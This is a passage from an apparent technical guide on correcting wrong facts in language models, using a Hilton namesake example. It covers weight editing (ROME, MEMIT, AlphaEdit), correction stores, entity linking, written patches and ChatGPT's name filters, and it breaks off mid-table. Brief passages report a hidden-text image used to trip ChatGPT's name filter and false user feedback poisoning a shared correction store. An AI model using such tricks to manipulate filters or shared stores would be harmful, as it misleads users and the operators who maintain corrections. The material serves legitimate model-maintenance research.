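These averages show roughly where the model looks up facts, but not where to edit a particular one. Meng and colleagues' edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, as the tracing suggested. But they conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, so a developer who traced the Hilton error might still not learn which layer to change.

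### The rank-one update

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method from the same paper, takes a subject, a relation and a new object, such as "the Hilton company", "is run by" and the chief executive's name. From these it computes two vectors:

- The key k\* represents the subject. ROME places the subject's name after 50 short random beginnings, runs the model on each, and averages the keys at the last token of the name.
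- The value v\* represents the new fact. ROME searches for an output of the feed-forward block that makes the model give the new object. It also keeps the model's continuation of "The Hilton company is a" close to the original, so that the company remains a company.

ROME then computes a change Δ that makes the block return the new value, (W + Δ)k\* = v\*. Many changes would do this, and ROME uses the one that disturbs the existing entries least. Let the columns of K be the keys already stored. If W was the best fit to the stored entries, any change Δ increases their total squared error by exactly ‖ΔK‖², the sum of the squared elements of ΔK. This increase depends on the stored keys only through their covariance C = KKᵀ, which measures how large the keys' components are in each direction.

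The task is therefore to minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the current output. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔC = uk\*ᵀ for some vector u, so Δ = uk\*ᵀC⁻¹. Putting this into Δk\* = r gives u = r / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), and the update is

Δ = r(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The update is called rank-one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stored during training, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

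In an invented example, each key has two numbers. The first stands for "Hilton" and the second for "hotel company", so the celebrity's key is (1, 0), Hyatt's is (0, 1) and the Hilton company's is (1, 1). The first number in a value is how strongly it pushes the model towards answering "Paris Hilton", and the second is how strongly it pushes the model towards the name of Hilton's chief executive. W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0).

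Before the edit, W returns (2, 0) for the celebrity and (0, 0) for Hyatt. It also returns (2, 0) for the Hilton company, because the company's key and the celebrity's key share the "Hilton" number. The developer wants (0, 2) for the company, so r = (−2, 2).

Suppose the sample text contains the celebrity's key three times and Hyatt's once. C then has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C⁻¹k\* = (1/3, 1) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 4/3. Dividing the first by the second gives the row (1/4, 3/4). Multiplying r by this row gives a Δ with rows (−0.5, −1.5) and (0.5, 1.5).

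The edited block now returns (0, 2) for the Hilton company, as intended. But its output for the celebrity has moved from (2, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). Its output for Hyatt has moved from (0, 0) to (−1.5, 1.5), so the model now leans towards naming Hilton's chief executive as the head of Hyatt. The covariance shifted most of the disturbance to Hyatt because Hyatt's key was rarer. Splitting the change equally between the two numbers would have increased the total disturbance by a third. Real keys have many more numbers and overlap less, but the keys for a company and a celebrity with the same surname may well overlap more than most.

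### Many edits and protected outputs

ROME edits one fact at a time and forces the new value to be exact. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed for thousands of facts at once, relaxes that requirement, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains. It minimises the combined error on old and new entries. With the new keys in K₁ and the gaps in R, the update is

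Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the estimated covariance multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000. A higher weight protects old entries more. If C₀ equals C in the Hilton example, MEMIT moves the company's output only four-sevenths of the way to its target.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first computes what the subject's representation should be after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current representation and this target, recalculates the model's internal states, and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains. The process continues through layer 8, which supplies all of the remainder. If every step succeeds, each layer contributes a sixth of the total and none has to change much.

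AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protects a chosen set of entries instead of trading them off against the new ones. Let K₀ hold the keys of facts to preserve, usually taken from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The method finds the directions that these keys do not use and builds a matrix P that removes everything else, so that PK₀ = 0. If the developer applies ΔP instead of Δ,

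(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the block's outputs for the preserved keys do not change at all. In practice few directions are completely unused, so AlphaEdit also counts those that the preserved keys barely use.

In the Hilton example, protecting the celebrity's key (1, 0) leaves only the second number free. The table compares the three methods' outputs, leaving out the AlphaEdit term that limits the size of the change.

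| Subject | Before | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit, celebrity protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton company | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.86, 1.14) | (0, 2) |
| Paris Hilton | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.71, 0.29) | (2, 0) |
| Hyatt | (0, 0) | (−1.5, 1.5) | (−0.86, 0.86) | (−2, 2) |

AlphaEdit does not affect the celebrity but damages Hyatt more than the other methods do. If the developer protected Hyatt too, no free direction would remain and the edit would be impossible. Real models have far more free directions, but the number is still finite, as *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) points out.

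### How researchers score an edit

Researchers mainly judge edits by reliability, generalisation and locality. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) also score portability, which others treat as part of generalisation. Each score is the share of test prompts on which the edited model gives the desired answer.

| Criterion | Example prompt | Desired answer |
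|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the edit works on its own prompt | "Who runs the Hilton chain?" | The chief executive |
| Generalisation: it carries over to rephrasings | "Who heads the Hilton corporation?" | The chief executive |
| Portability: it carries over to implications | A question asking which company the chief executive runs | Hilton |
| Locality: other answers stay the same | "Who runs Hyatt?" | Same as before the edit |

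The scores mean little on their own, because an unedited model has perfect locality, and a model that answered every question with the chief executive's name would have perfect reliability and generalisation. Portability is difficult for ROME because its edits work in one direction. An edit that teaches the model who runs Hilton does not teach it which company that person runs, so the developer needs a second edit.

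Measured locality also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Meng and colleagues warn that questions about random facts are not a sensitive test, because damage is most likely to affect related subjects. Questions about Hyatt and about Paris Hilton's family therefore test the locality of the Hilton correction much better than questions about, say, a clock tower in London.

### When the subject is the problem

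Editing a stored fact is meant for cases where the model has the right subject but the wrong object. That might be true of "Who runs the Hilton chain?" if the model has stored one false fact about the company. But if the model is confusing the company with the woman who shares its name, it could also give wrong answers about who founded the company, who owns it and where it is based. Each of these relations would need its own edit, and the confusion would remain.

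The question "When did the Paris Hilton open?" is less suited to this kind of edit. The model answers with the celebrity's correct year of birth, so there is no false fact to replace. If the developer enters "Paris Hilton" as the subject, ROME computes the key from random beginnings that do not mention a hotel. The key will probably represent the celebrity, and the edit could then attach the hotel's opening year to her.

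This is an inference from how ROME works, and CounterFact, a standard benchmark that Meng and colleagues built to test edits, could easily miss the problem. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true fact with a false one. To measure locality, it tests subjects for which the original answer is also true. If an edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, for instance, CounterFact tests whether the model still identifies other physicists as physicists. It does not test people or places that share the edited subject's name.

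A related limitation is that MEMIT does not allow two objects for the same subject and relation. For example, "Paris Hilton is located in Paris" may be true of a hotel while the woman is in Los Angeles, but the two facts conflict if both subjects are called "Paris Hilton". The developer could call the hotel "the Paris Hilton hotel", which would give it a different last token and so a different key, but the edit might then not help users who leave out the word "hotel".

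AlphaEdit doesn't solve this either. Suresh and Hariharan note that its guarantee assumes the editor has found the right key for the subject. If the key is wrong, the guarantee doesn't cover the knowledge the developer meant to preserve.

A sentence can distinguish two subjects better than a subject-relation-object triple can. *EvoEdit* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that triples miss the relationships among facts, and that software for extracting them from text makes mistakes. An expert's comment that Paris Hilton "belongs to the founder's family but doesn't run the company" is hard to write as a triple, because its second half rules out an answer without supplying one. The paper's benchmark contains 16,835 edits written as ordinary text, but it tests whether a model can learn changed facts about people and organisations, not whether it can tell namesakes apart.

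### From test scores to written answers

Early papers reported nearly perfect edits. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this success came from how researchers had tested the edits. Yang and Sun's team collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited each model on the questions it had answered wrongly. Across six editing methods on Llama-2-7B, the edited model gave the right answer 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

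The usual tests rely on teacher forcing, which means the tester supplies the correct earlier words of an answer while the model predicts the next one. Suppose a test asks whom Grete Stern married. The correct answer is Horacio Coppola, but the edited model would write "Francis Coppola" on its own. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies "Horacio" anyway, the model adds "Coppola", and it gets half marks. The tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, so they would miss the error if a model named Hilton's chief executive and then added "together with Paris Hilton".

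The 38.5% average understates how well weight editing did, because it includes two methods that store edits in added memory. Those two scored 1.2% and 21.6%, while the four that changed existing weights averaged 52%. The table shows single-edit results for three of those four. "Fine-tuned" refers to a restricted form of fine-tuning called FT-M, and the ROME figures are for a refined version of ROME.

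| Method | Llama-2-7B, usual test | Llama-2-7B, free answer | Llama-3-8B, usual test | Llama-3-8B, free answer | Llama-3-8B, free answer to a rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 100.0% | 61.1% | 100.0% | 56.0% | 57.6% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% |

Even in the best result, three out of ten single edits failed when the model wrote its own answer. However, Yang and colleagues found that single edits had only minor side effects. A developer could therefore try a single edit, test it on answers the model writes itself, and discard it if it fails.

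Models that write out their reasoning are harder to edit. Ren and colleagues edited a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with eight billion weights and found that it could produce the right next word but then return to the old fact in its reasoning. After a single ROME edit, the model gave the new answer 36% of the time. Such an assistant might begin with the chief executive's name but return to Paris Hilton as it reasons.

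### One edit after another

An operator that receives complaints every week may edit the same model many times. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested successive edits on GPT-J and found that neighbouring facts deteriorated steadily under both ROME and MEMIT. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT. When Yang and colleagues repeated their realistic test after 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10%.

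AlphaEdit keeps working through more edits than MEMIT. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, Fang and colleagues reported 98.9% reliability and 94.2% generalisation on CounterFact for AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. An edit counts as successful in these scores if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so they don't measure how often the model would write the new answer. Locality also fell from 89.5% to 67.9% despite AlphaEdit's guarantee, probably because the guarantee covers the sampled facts and the test uses others.

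Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these three scores closely and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage varied among newer models. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and their handling of requests they should refuse, so an operator has to test for these problems as well as for wrong facts.

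AlphaEdit's results under realistic conditions vary so much between studies that it is a poor baseline for judging newer methods. All three studies below used the ZsRE question set, sequential edits and free-form answers.

| Study | Model | Edits | AlphaEdit's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Whole dataset | 69.5% |
| *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 743 | 53.8% |
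| *EtCon* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 18.7% |

The studies differ in how they judged answers, among other things. Ren and colleagues found AlphaEdit sensitive to its settings and to the type of model. In their tests, a retrieval method that left the weights unchanged did better than every weight editor. On the distilled DeepSeek model, the retrieval method reached 90% reliability after a series of edits, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit and 1% for ROME.

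Their explanation for the damage is that a model's internal representations use some directions much more than others. They divide the change that an edit makes along direction k by the typical size of the model's activity in that direction:

R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

Here c_k is the change, n is the number of sample inputs, and σ_k measures the total activity along that direction across the sample. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, σ is about 4,900 for the most active direction and 0.00004 for the least active. The same absolute change is therefore more than 100 million times larger, relative to σ, along the least active direction than along the most active. If successive edits push the same way, R_k grows in proportion to the number of edits.

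Ren and colleagues accept that a large R_k does not by itself imply wrong answers, since a huge relative change in a direction the model hardly uses may not matter. Reliability fell as R_k rose for MEMIT and ROME, with rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.86, but for AlphaEdit the correlation was only −0.20 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the strong correlations may not be causal, because distortion and errors both increase as edits accumulate. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis and do not reject weight editing altogether.

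An operator may be able to avoid long sequences of edits by keeping the original model and applying all the corrections so far in one batch whenever a new one arrives. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, reaching 96.7% reliability and 89.7% generalisation. They did not test free-form answers on these facts, so the true success rate could be much lower.

### Attempts to make edits last

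Three recent papers address these failures with models of seven or eight billion weights. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that an edited model can store a fact without using it when it writes an answer. Their method first trains a few feed-forward layers so that the model gives the new answer at the end of its own reasoning. To limit side effects, the training stops raising a word's probability once it has risen by a set proportion. In a second stage, called consolidation, the model writes several complete answers to each question whose answer was edited, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the group's average.

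Consolidation helped older methods too. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the reliability of restricted fine-tuning from 16.6% to 62.9% and that of AlphaEdit from 18.7% to 50.4%. Consolidation without a prior edit raised the score only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the model had to store the new facts before it could learn to use them. On Qwen2.5-7B, the complete method reached 59.6% to 75.1% reliability with 1,000 successive edits from each of three datasets. Locality was four to seven points below that of the unedited model.

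This is strong evidence that poor results with free answers do not mean that the weights cannot hold a correction. But consolidation retrains the model on the edited questions, which makes the method much less simple than a one-step formula and closer to fine-tuning.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, challenge the idea that each edit makes the next one harder. They studied editors that use lifelong normalisation, which puts the numbers describing each edit on a common scale before the editor calculates the weight change. The editor keeps a running mean m and standard deviation s for each number, and replaces its value z with (z − m)/s. For example, a value of 50 becomes 2 if the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 20. This makes an unusual edit less likely to cause an outsized change.

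Two such editors remained effective through 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made in 200 steps, but collapsed without the normalisation. The second half of the edits also worked better after the first half than on its own. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the running averages, which become more accurate as edits accumulate. Their theory assumes that the edits come from a single stable distribution, but real complaints might concern hotels one week and court cases the next.

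Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, add two tasks to each edit. The model practises a few earlier corrections and learns to prefer the better of two responses to an unrelated request, with the loss

−log σ(log p(better) − log p(worse))

where σ is now the S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability. The method also removes the part of each weight change that would overlap with earlier edits. The preference examples are meant to preserve the model's general writing ability, so they don't teach it to prefer a chief executive's name to Paris Hilton's.

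On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with edits from the MQuAKE dataset, the method gave the new answer freely 83.0% of the time and 80.0% when the question was rephrased, compared with 60.4% and 51.4% for AlphaEdit. Questions that required several steps of reasoning remained difficult; the method scored 18.4% on them and AlphaEdit 7.9%. After 743 edits from ZsRE, the method again had higher reliability than AlphaEdit but lower locality (13.3% against 18.7%).

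These results weaken the case that editing must fail after a few hundred corrections. The experiments used open models and benchmark facts, so they do not show how editing would perform in a commercial assistant. ROME's inventors presented it as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training.

### Editing against fine-tuning

The obvious alternative to an edit is to fine-tune the model on the correct answer. Early evidence favoured editing. The table shows CounterFact scores from Meng and colleagues, who applied each method to GPT-2 XL one fact at a time.

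| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to other subjects or failed to carry it over to rephrasings, while ROME avoided both problems. ROME's advantage is not consistent when the model answers freely. In Yang and colleagues' single-edit results, restricted fine-tuning did slightly better than ROME on Llama-2-7B and worse on Llama-3-8B. On rephrased questions, it did much better on Llama-2-7B (56.0% against 41.1%) and about the same on Llama-3-8B.

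Neither approach is consistently better across 1,000 edits. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, restricted fine-tuning scored 34.1% on ordinary questions and AlphaEdit 18.2%, but on CounterFact AlphaEdit scored 61.0% and restricted fine-tuning 27.9%. Results also depend on the type of fine-tuning. Another version, FT-L, scored only 2% after a single edit in Ren and colleagues' test on the distilled DeepSeek model, so a method reported to beat "fine-tuning" may have been compared with a very weak version of it.

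Most of these comparisons also fine-tune on one fact at a time, which leaves out fine-tuning's main strength, the ability to train on many facts together. A developer correcting the Hilton error would train on counterexamples and protected facts together, but an editor that takes only a subject, relation and object cannot use them this way. Training on many facts together also avoids a sequence of separate changes. When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, fine-tuning on all of them reached 69.6% reliability, compared with 21.0% for ROME after separate edits, though MEMIT did much better than both.

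The developer can choose between a single edit and fine-tuning on counterexamples by testing the model on other facts with retrieval off. If its answers are right about who founded the Hilton company and where the company is based, and wrong only about who runs it, a single edit is worth trying. If its answers also attribute the celebrity's age to the company or her birthday to the hotel, the model is confusing the subjects, and fine-tuning is the better choice.

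## Correcting answers without changing the weights

A company that rents its model cannot edit the weights, and a developer who is able to edit them may not want to risk side effects on other answers. Both can instead correct the pages the model reads, the text sent with a question, or the answer before it reaches the user. These corrections can take effect within minutes, but they all need software that recognises when a correction applies, which is difficult when people share a name.

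### Resolving the name before fetching pages

Retrieval usually looks for pages that resemble the question. The question "When did the Paris Hilton open?" resembles both a hotel's history page and a biography of Paris Hilton, so the search may return both. The model can then merge two accurate pages and give her birth year as the hotel's opening year.

Entity linking means deciding which entry in a catalogue of people, places and organisations a name refers to. If it happens before the search, it can keep the biography out. In an invented catalogue, H1 is the celebrity, H2 the hotel company, H3 a hotel in Paris and H4 the city. The assistant would handle the question like this:

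1. It marks "the Paris Hilton" as the name to resolve.
2. It looks up the entries that can go by that name, H1 and H3.
3. It scores both against the rest of the question. "The" and "open" suit a hotel, so H3 scores 0.88 and H1 scores 0.12.
4. It searches only the pages tagged H3.
5. It gives the model those pages and rewrites the question as "When did the Paris Hilton (a hotel in Paris) open?"

The rewriting matters because a model may still prefer the more popular meaning of a name. Stating the entity's type reduced such mistakes in Sedova and colleagues' tests. For a search such as "Paris Hilton reviews", where the scores would be close, the assistant should ask whether the user means the person or the hotel.

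If the linker chooses H1, every page it fetches will be about the celebrity. The assistant may then give her year of birth and cite an accurate biography for it. This is harder to notice than a merge because the sources all agree. The linker also needs a "none of these" option, since a catalogue without the hotel would leave the celebrity as the only candidate.

A mistake in the catalogue does more damage than a single wrong link. If someone merges H1 and H3 because their names match, the pages about both get the same tag, and the original error can return for any question about either. Hu and colleagues found such merges in manual checks, so this is a realistic risk in a large catalogue.

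Some questions require information about two entities. To answer "Is Paris Hilton related to the founder of Hilton Hotels?", the assistant should fetch the pages for each entity separately and label each set. Under a strict rule of one entity per question, the assistant would miss a true connection.

### Storing corrections beside the model

If even good pages don't answer the question, the operator can add the answer to a correction store, a database of approved corrections that software searches when the model responds. The software has to select the right correction and get the model to use it.

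In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) built an early store of user feedback for GPT-3. Along with each answer, the model generated its interpretation of the question, so a user could correct a misunderstanding without knowing the answer. The system saved the question with the user's comment, then attached the comment to any later question that was similar enough.

This method suits questions like "When did the Paris Hilton open?", which the model can misread without holding a false fact that needs replacing. A user could reply, "By 'the Paris Hilton' I mean the hotel." With simulated users, MemPrompt raised the share of word questions, such as requests for synonyms, that GPT-3 understood correctly from 37% to 98%. On ethical questions with written feedback, accuracy rose only from 34.4% to 45.2%. In a sample of those ethical questions, about a third of the misunderstandings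 involved feedback that did not fit the question.

Madaan and colleagues assumed that nobody would give hostile feedback. In a public assistant, a user could add a false claim to a shared store, such as that Paris Hilton runs the Hilton hotel chain, so someone has to approve each entry first.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, added a second, smaller model that answers when a correction applies. Their system, SERAC, works as follows:

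answer(x) = h(z\*, x) if g(z\*, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

Here x is the question and g(z, x) is the estimated probability that correction z applies to it. The correction with the highest probability is z\*. The original model is f, and the smaller model, h, takes both the correction and the question as input.

With ten corrections in the store, SERAC gave the corrected answer to 98.6% of rephrased questions and scored 91.3% on a harder set that included implications and true-or-false questions. The original model, T5-large, scored 48.7% and 27.8% when corrections selected in the same way were simply added to its input, apparently because it did not use much of the added text.

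SERAC's errors came mainly from its selector, which missed 14.5% of the difficult questions that a correction covered and wrongly matched 3.3% of the difficult questions that no correction covered. A difficult uncovered question might ask about the USS Sumner when the stored correction concerns the USS Lawrence. On a fact-checking task, wrong matches rose to 29.4% of the difficult cases. Wrong matches tend to produce wrong answers, because the smaller model answered only 4.2% of the difficult uncovered questions correctly when it had to.

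### LightEdit and the problem of selection

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, April 2026) introduces LightEdit, which retrieves the five stored facts closest to the question. A small classifier then judges whether each fact is relevant. If none is, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the model reads the relevant facts with the question, and LightEdit makes the old answer less likely.

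It does this by adjusting the probability of the answer's first token:

log p′ = log p(token | correction, question) − α log p(token | subject, relation)

The last term reflects what the model would have answered without the correction, and α is 0.2. In an invented example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.7 without the correction and 0.5 with it, while the first token of the chief executive's name rises from 0.01 to 0.4. "Paris" would still be more likely without the adjustment, which divides 0.5 by 0.7^0.2 and 0.4 by 0.01^0.2. The resulting scores are about 0.54 and 1.00, so the answer starts with the right name.

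The table shows results on the ZsRE question set after 1,000 successive corrections to a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightEdit | 95.4% | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| Without the relevance classifier | 89.0% | 91.1% | 46.1% |
| Without the probability adjustment | 89.8% | 89.8% | 99.8% |
| Without either | 90.2% | 92.2% | 46.0% |
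| AlphaEdit, which changes the weights | 91.4% | 57.3% | 37.9% |

Without either component, the system gives the model the five closest facts. This produced the new answer 90.2% of the time, far more often than the similar method that Mitchell and colleagues tried on T5-large. The models and tests differ, but newer models seem much better at using the corrections they are given. However, irrelevant corrections changed more than half of the answers that should have stayed the same, so selecting relevant corrections is still essential.

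The scores probably overstate how well LightEdit would work in an assistant. AlphaEdit was far more reliable in this test than on ZsRE when models wrote free-form answers, which suggests that this test is easier. LightEdit also missed nearly one in five rephrasings on CounterFact, where its generalisation was 81.4%.

A company that rents its model may be unable to adjust token probabilities, but it can still select relevant corrections and add them to the question. In Jung and colleagues' test, leaving out the adjustment reduced reliability by less than six points.

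### A wrong match and a missed match

Suppose the store's only entry is that the hotel company's chief executive, not Paris Hilton, runs the Hilton chain. The software applies this entry to any question with a match score of at least 0.5. The scores below are invented. Conrad Hilton founded the company.

| Question | Score | Should the correction apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heads the Hilton corporation? | 0.93 | Yes | Right answer |
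| Who runs Paris Hilton's perfume business? | 0.71 | No | Wrong match: the assistant names the hotel company's chief executive |
| Who's the boss at Hilton? | 0.66 | Yes | Right answer |
| Who is in charge of the company Conrad Hilton founded? | 0.34 | Yes | Missed match: the assistant still names Paris Hilton |

No threshold gives the right result for all four questions. Raising the threshold to 0.75 prevents the wrong match but also excludes the question about the boss at Hilton. Lowering it to 0.3 includes the question about Conrad Hilton's company but keeps the wrong match.

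A missed match leaves the old error in place, but a wrong match can create a new one. The model might have answered the perfume question correctly without the correction. The operator may not notice such errors unless the tests include questions about the celebrity's own businesses.

Entity linking can reduce both problems. If the entry has the identifier H2, the software can require a question to be about H2 before applying the correction. The perfume business is a different company, so the correction would no longer apply to questions about it. "The company Conrad Hilton founded" refers to H2, so the software could accept a lower score for that question. This works only as well as the linker, which has to resolve descriptions as well as names.

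### Writing the condition into the correction

An operator can also write down when a correction applies instead of leaving it to a similarity score. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, corrected text classifiers with sentences of the form "If this condition holds, then this follows." Their formula is

Fix(x) = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x)

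where c is the condition, q the consequence and x the text. The gate g estimates the probability that the condition holds. I is the prediction that takes the consequence into account, and f is the original prediction. If there are several patches, the system uses the one with the highest g.

For example, a classifier might decide whether a question is about a hotel, with the patch "If the question asks when the Paris Hilton opened, then the Paris Hilton is a hotel." Suppose the original model gives "hotel" a probability of 0.1 and the patched prediction is 0.95. If g is 0.9, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.87. For "When did Paris Hilton open her first shop?", g might be 0.05, and the result would stay low at about 0.14. (These numbers are invented.)

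Murty and colleagues trained the gate on artificial examples and then tested it on real reviews. One set contained slang such as "bomb", which is praise when it describes a taco but not when it means an explosive. Simple patches raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2%. On control sentences that used the words in their ordinary senses, accuracy stayed at 100%, while a rule that automatically replaced the words reduced it to 88.1%. A model must use context in a similar way to tell a hotel from a woman with the same name.

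The results were less reassuring on another task, deciding whether a text shows that two people are married. Seven patches together raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9 out of 100, but six of the seven lowered it when used alone, one of them to 49.4. The gate often accepted patches that did not apply, but with all seven available, a better-fitting patch usually scored higher and replaced the wrong one. An operator who adds or deletes one patch therefore has to retest the others.

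Patches can save labelling work. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches on the marriage task and on reviews that mention star ratings. It needed only 16 examples on the slang reviews, but more fine-tuning made the model worse on the control sentences.

Current chat models can follow many written conditions without special training, so the travel company could add its Hilton rule to the instructions that accompany every question. But no separate component checks whether the rule applies to a given question, so the model may use it where it does not belong. The LightEdit results without the relevance classifier suggest that sending hundreds of such rules with every question is risky.

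### Blocking a name

An output filter acts after the model has written some or all of an answer. The simplest kind stops any answer that contains a forbidden name. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". It stopped partway through an answer, deleted the text and showed an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024) reported that users then had to open a new chat to continue.

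Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter and lists five other names that triggered it: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, may have been the first. Fortune (2023) covered his complaint that ChatGPT had listed him among the people found guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers said he had reported the bribes. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023, Ars Technica had found that his name alone stopped the chatbot, a much broader restriction than filtering out those statements.

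OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. It later removed the block on David Mayer, saying that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", but did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names. OpenAI probably blocked the other names because of complaints about false statements, though Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls this speculation. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him about ChatGPT's false claim that someone had accused him of sexual harassment.

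Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer, if any, the block was meant for. One candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester whose name had already caused him trouble because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used it as an alias, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*. OpenAI would not say whether this was connected to the block.

A name filter blocks true statements along with false ones. Blocking "Jonathan Turley" stops the false accusation but also stops ChatGPT from discussing his books. The filter also affects everyone else who shares a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. People can also exploit the filter. The engineer Riley Goodside hid that name in faint lettering in an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the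 image.

The same filter can miss the person it is meant to protect, because it only matches a sequence of letters. Some users suspected that the target was David Mayer de Rothschild, a film producer, but ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild". De Rothschild told reporters that he had not asked for a block.

Suppose a travel assistant mentions "Paris Hilton" in 1,000 answers, and 30 of them wrongly say that she runs the hotel chain (both numbers are invented). Blocking the name would stop all 1,000 answers, including those about booking a hotel that people call the Paris Hilton. The assistant could still make the same false claim without her name, by saying that "the founder's great-granddaughter" runs the chain.

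A narrower filter would look for the claim instead of the name. A second model could check whether an answer asserts, in any wording, that Paris Hilton runs the hotel company, and replace that sentence with the approved correction. It could also match the wrong sentence or miss the claim, but a wrong match would affect one answer instead of everything about her. The filter has to finish before the user sees the text, so answers would take slightly longer to appear.

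Entrepreneur reported that after OpenAI lifted the block, ChatGPT answered a question about David Mayer by saying that the name could refer to several people and asking for more details. That is a better response to a shared name than not answering or guessing.

### Choosing among the options

The table compares the options. The times are rough estimates that leave out checking and approval.

| Option | Speed | Undoing it | Rephrased questions | Harm to namesakes |
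|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity linking and retrieval | Slow to build, then minutes to correct a page or tag | Restore the page or tag | Covers them if the linker recognises the entity | A wrong link can give one person another's history |
| Correction store | Minutes | Delete the entry | LightEdit covered 81% to 96%, depending on the benchmark | Wrong matches; identifiers should reduce them |
| Written condition | Minutes if the model already follows such rules | Delete the rule and retest the others | Depends on how well the model judges the condition | Small if the condition clearly separates the entities |
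| Name filter | Minutes | Remove the name | Blocks every wording with the name and none without it | Severe, because it affects everyone with that name |

A correction store works best for the question of who runs the Hilton chain, provided each entry carries an identifier. The store is quick to change, and deleting an entry removes its effect, which is hard to guarantee for an edit to the weights. Entity linking works better for "When did the Paris Hilton open?" because the assistant needs to find the right subject before it looks for a date.

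Filters are best reserved for temporarily hiding severe claims. The operator should filter only the claim if it can. If it can't, it should block the person's name until a narrower correction is ready. Whether a block satisfies the legal duty to correct personal data is a separate question.

Each of these corrections affects only the system that contains it. ChatGPT's name filter did not affect companies that used OpenAI's models through its developer interface, so they avoided the needless refusals but also got no protection from the false statements. The travel company's Hilton correction would not help the model's other customers, who would have to report and correct the same error themselves unless the developer fixed the model.

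## Testing, releasing and maintaining a correction

Bhatt and colleagues reported an anecdote about an organisation that had no procedure for changing a wrong association. An organisation that wants such a procedure today can take most of the steps from published practice and infer the rest from how different repairs behave.

| Step | In the Hilton case | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
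| Reproduce the error | Repeat the reported question on the same model version, with retrieval on and off | Developers' advice on what a report should contain; the repetition is inferred |
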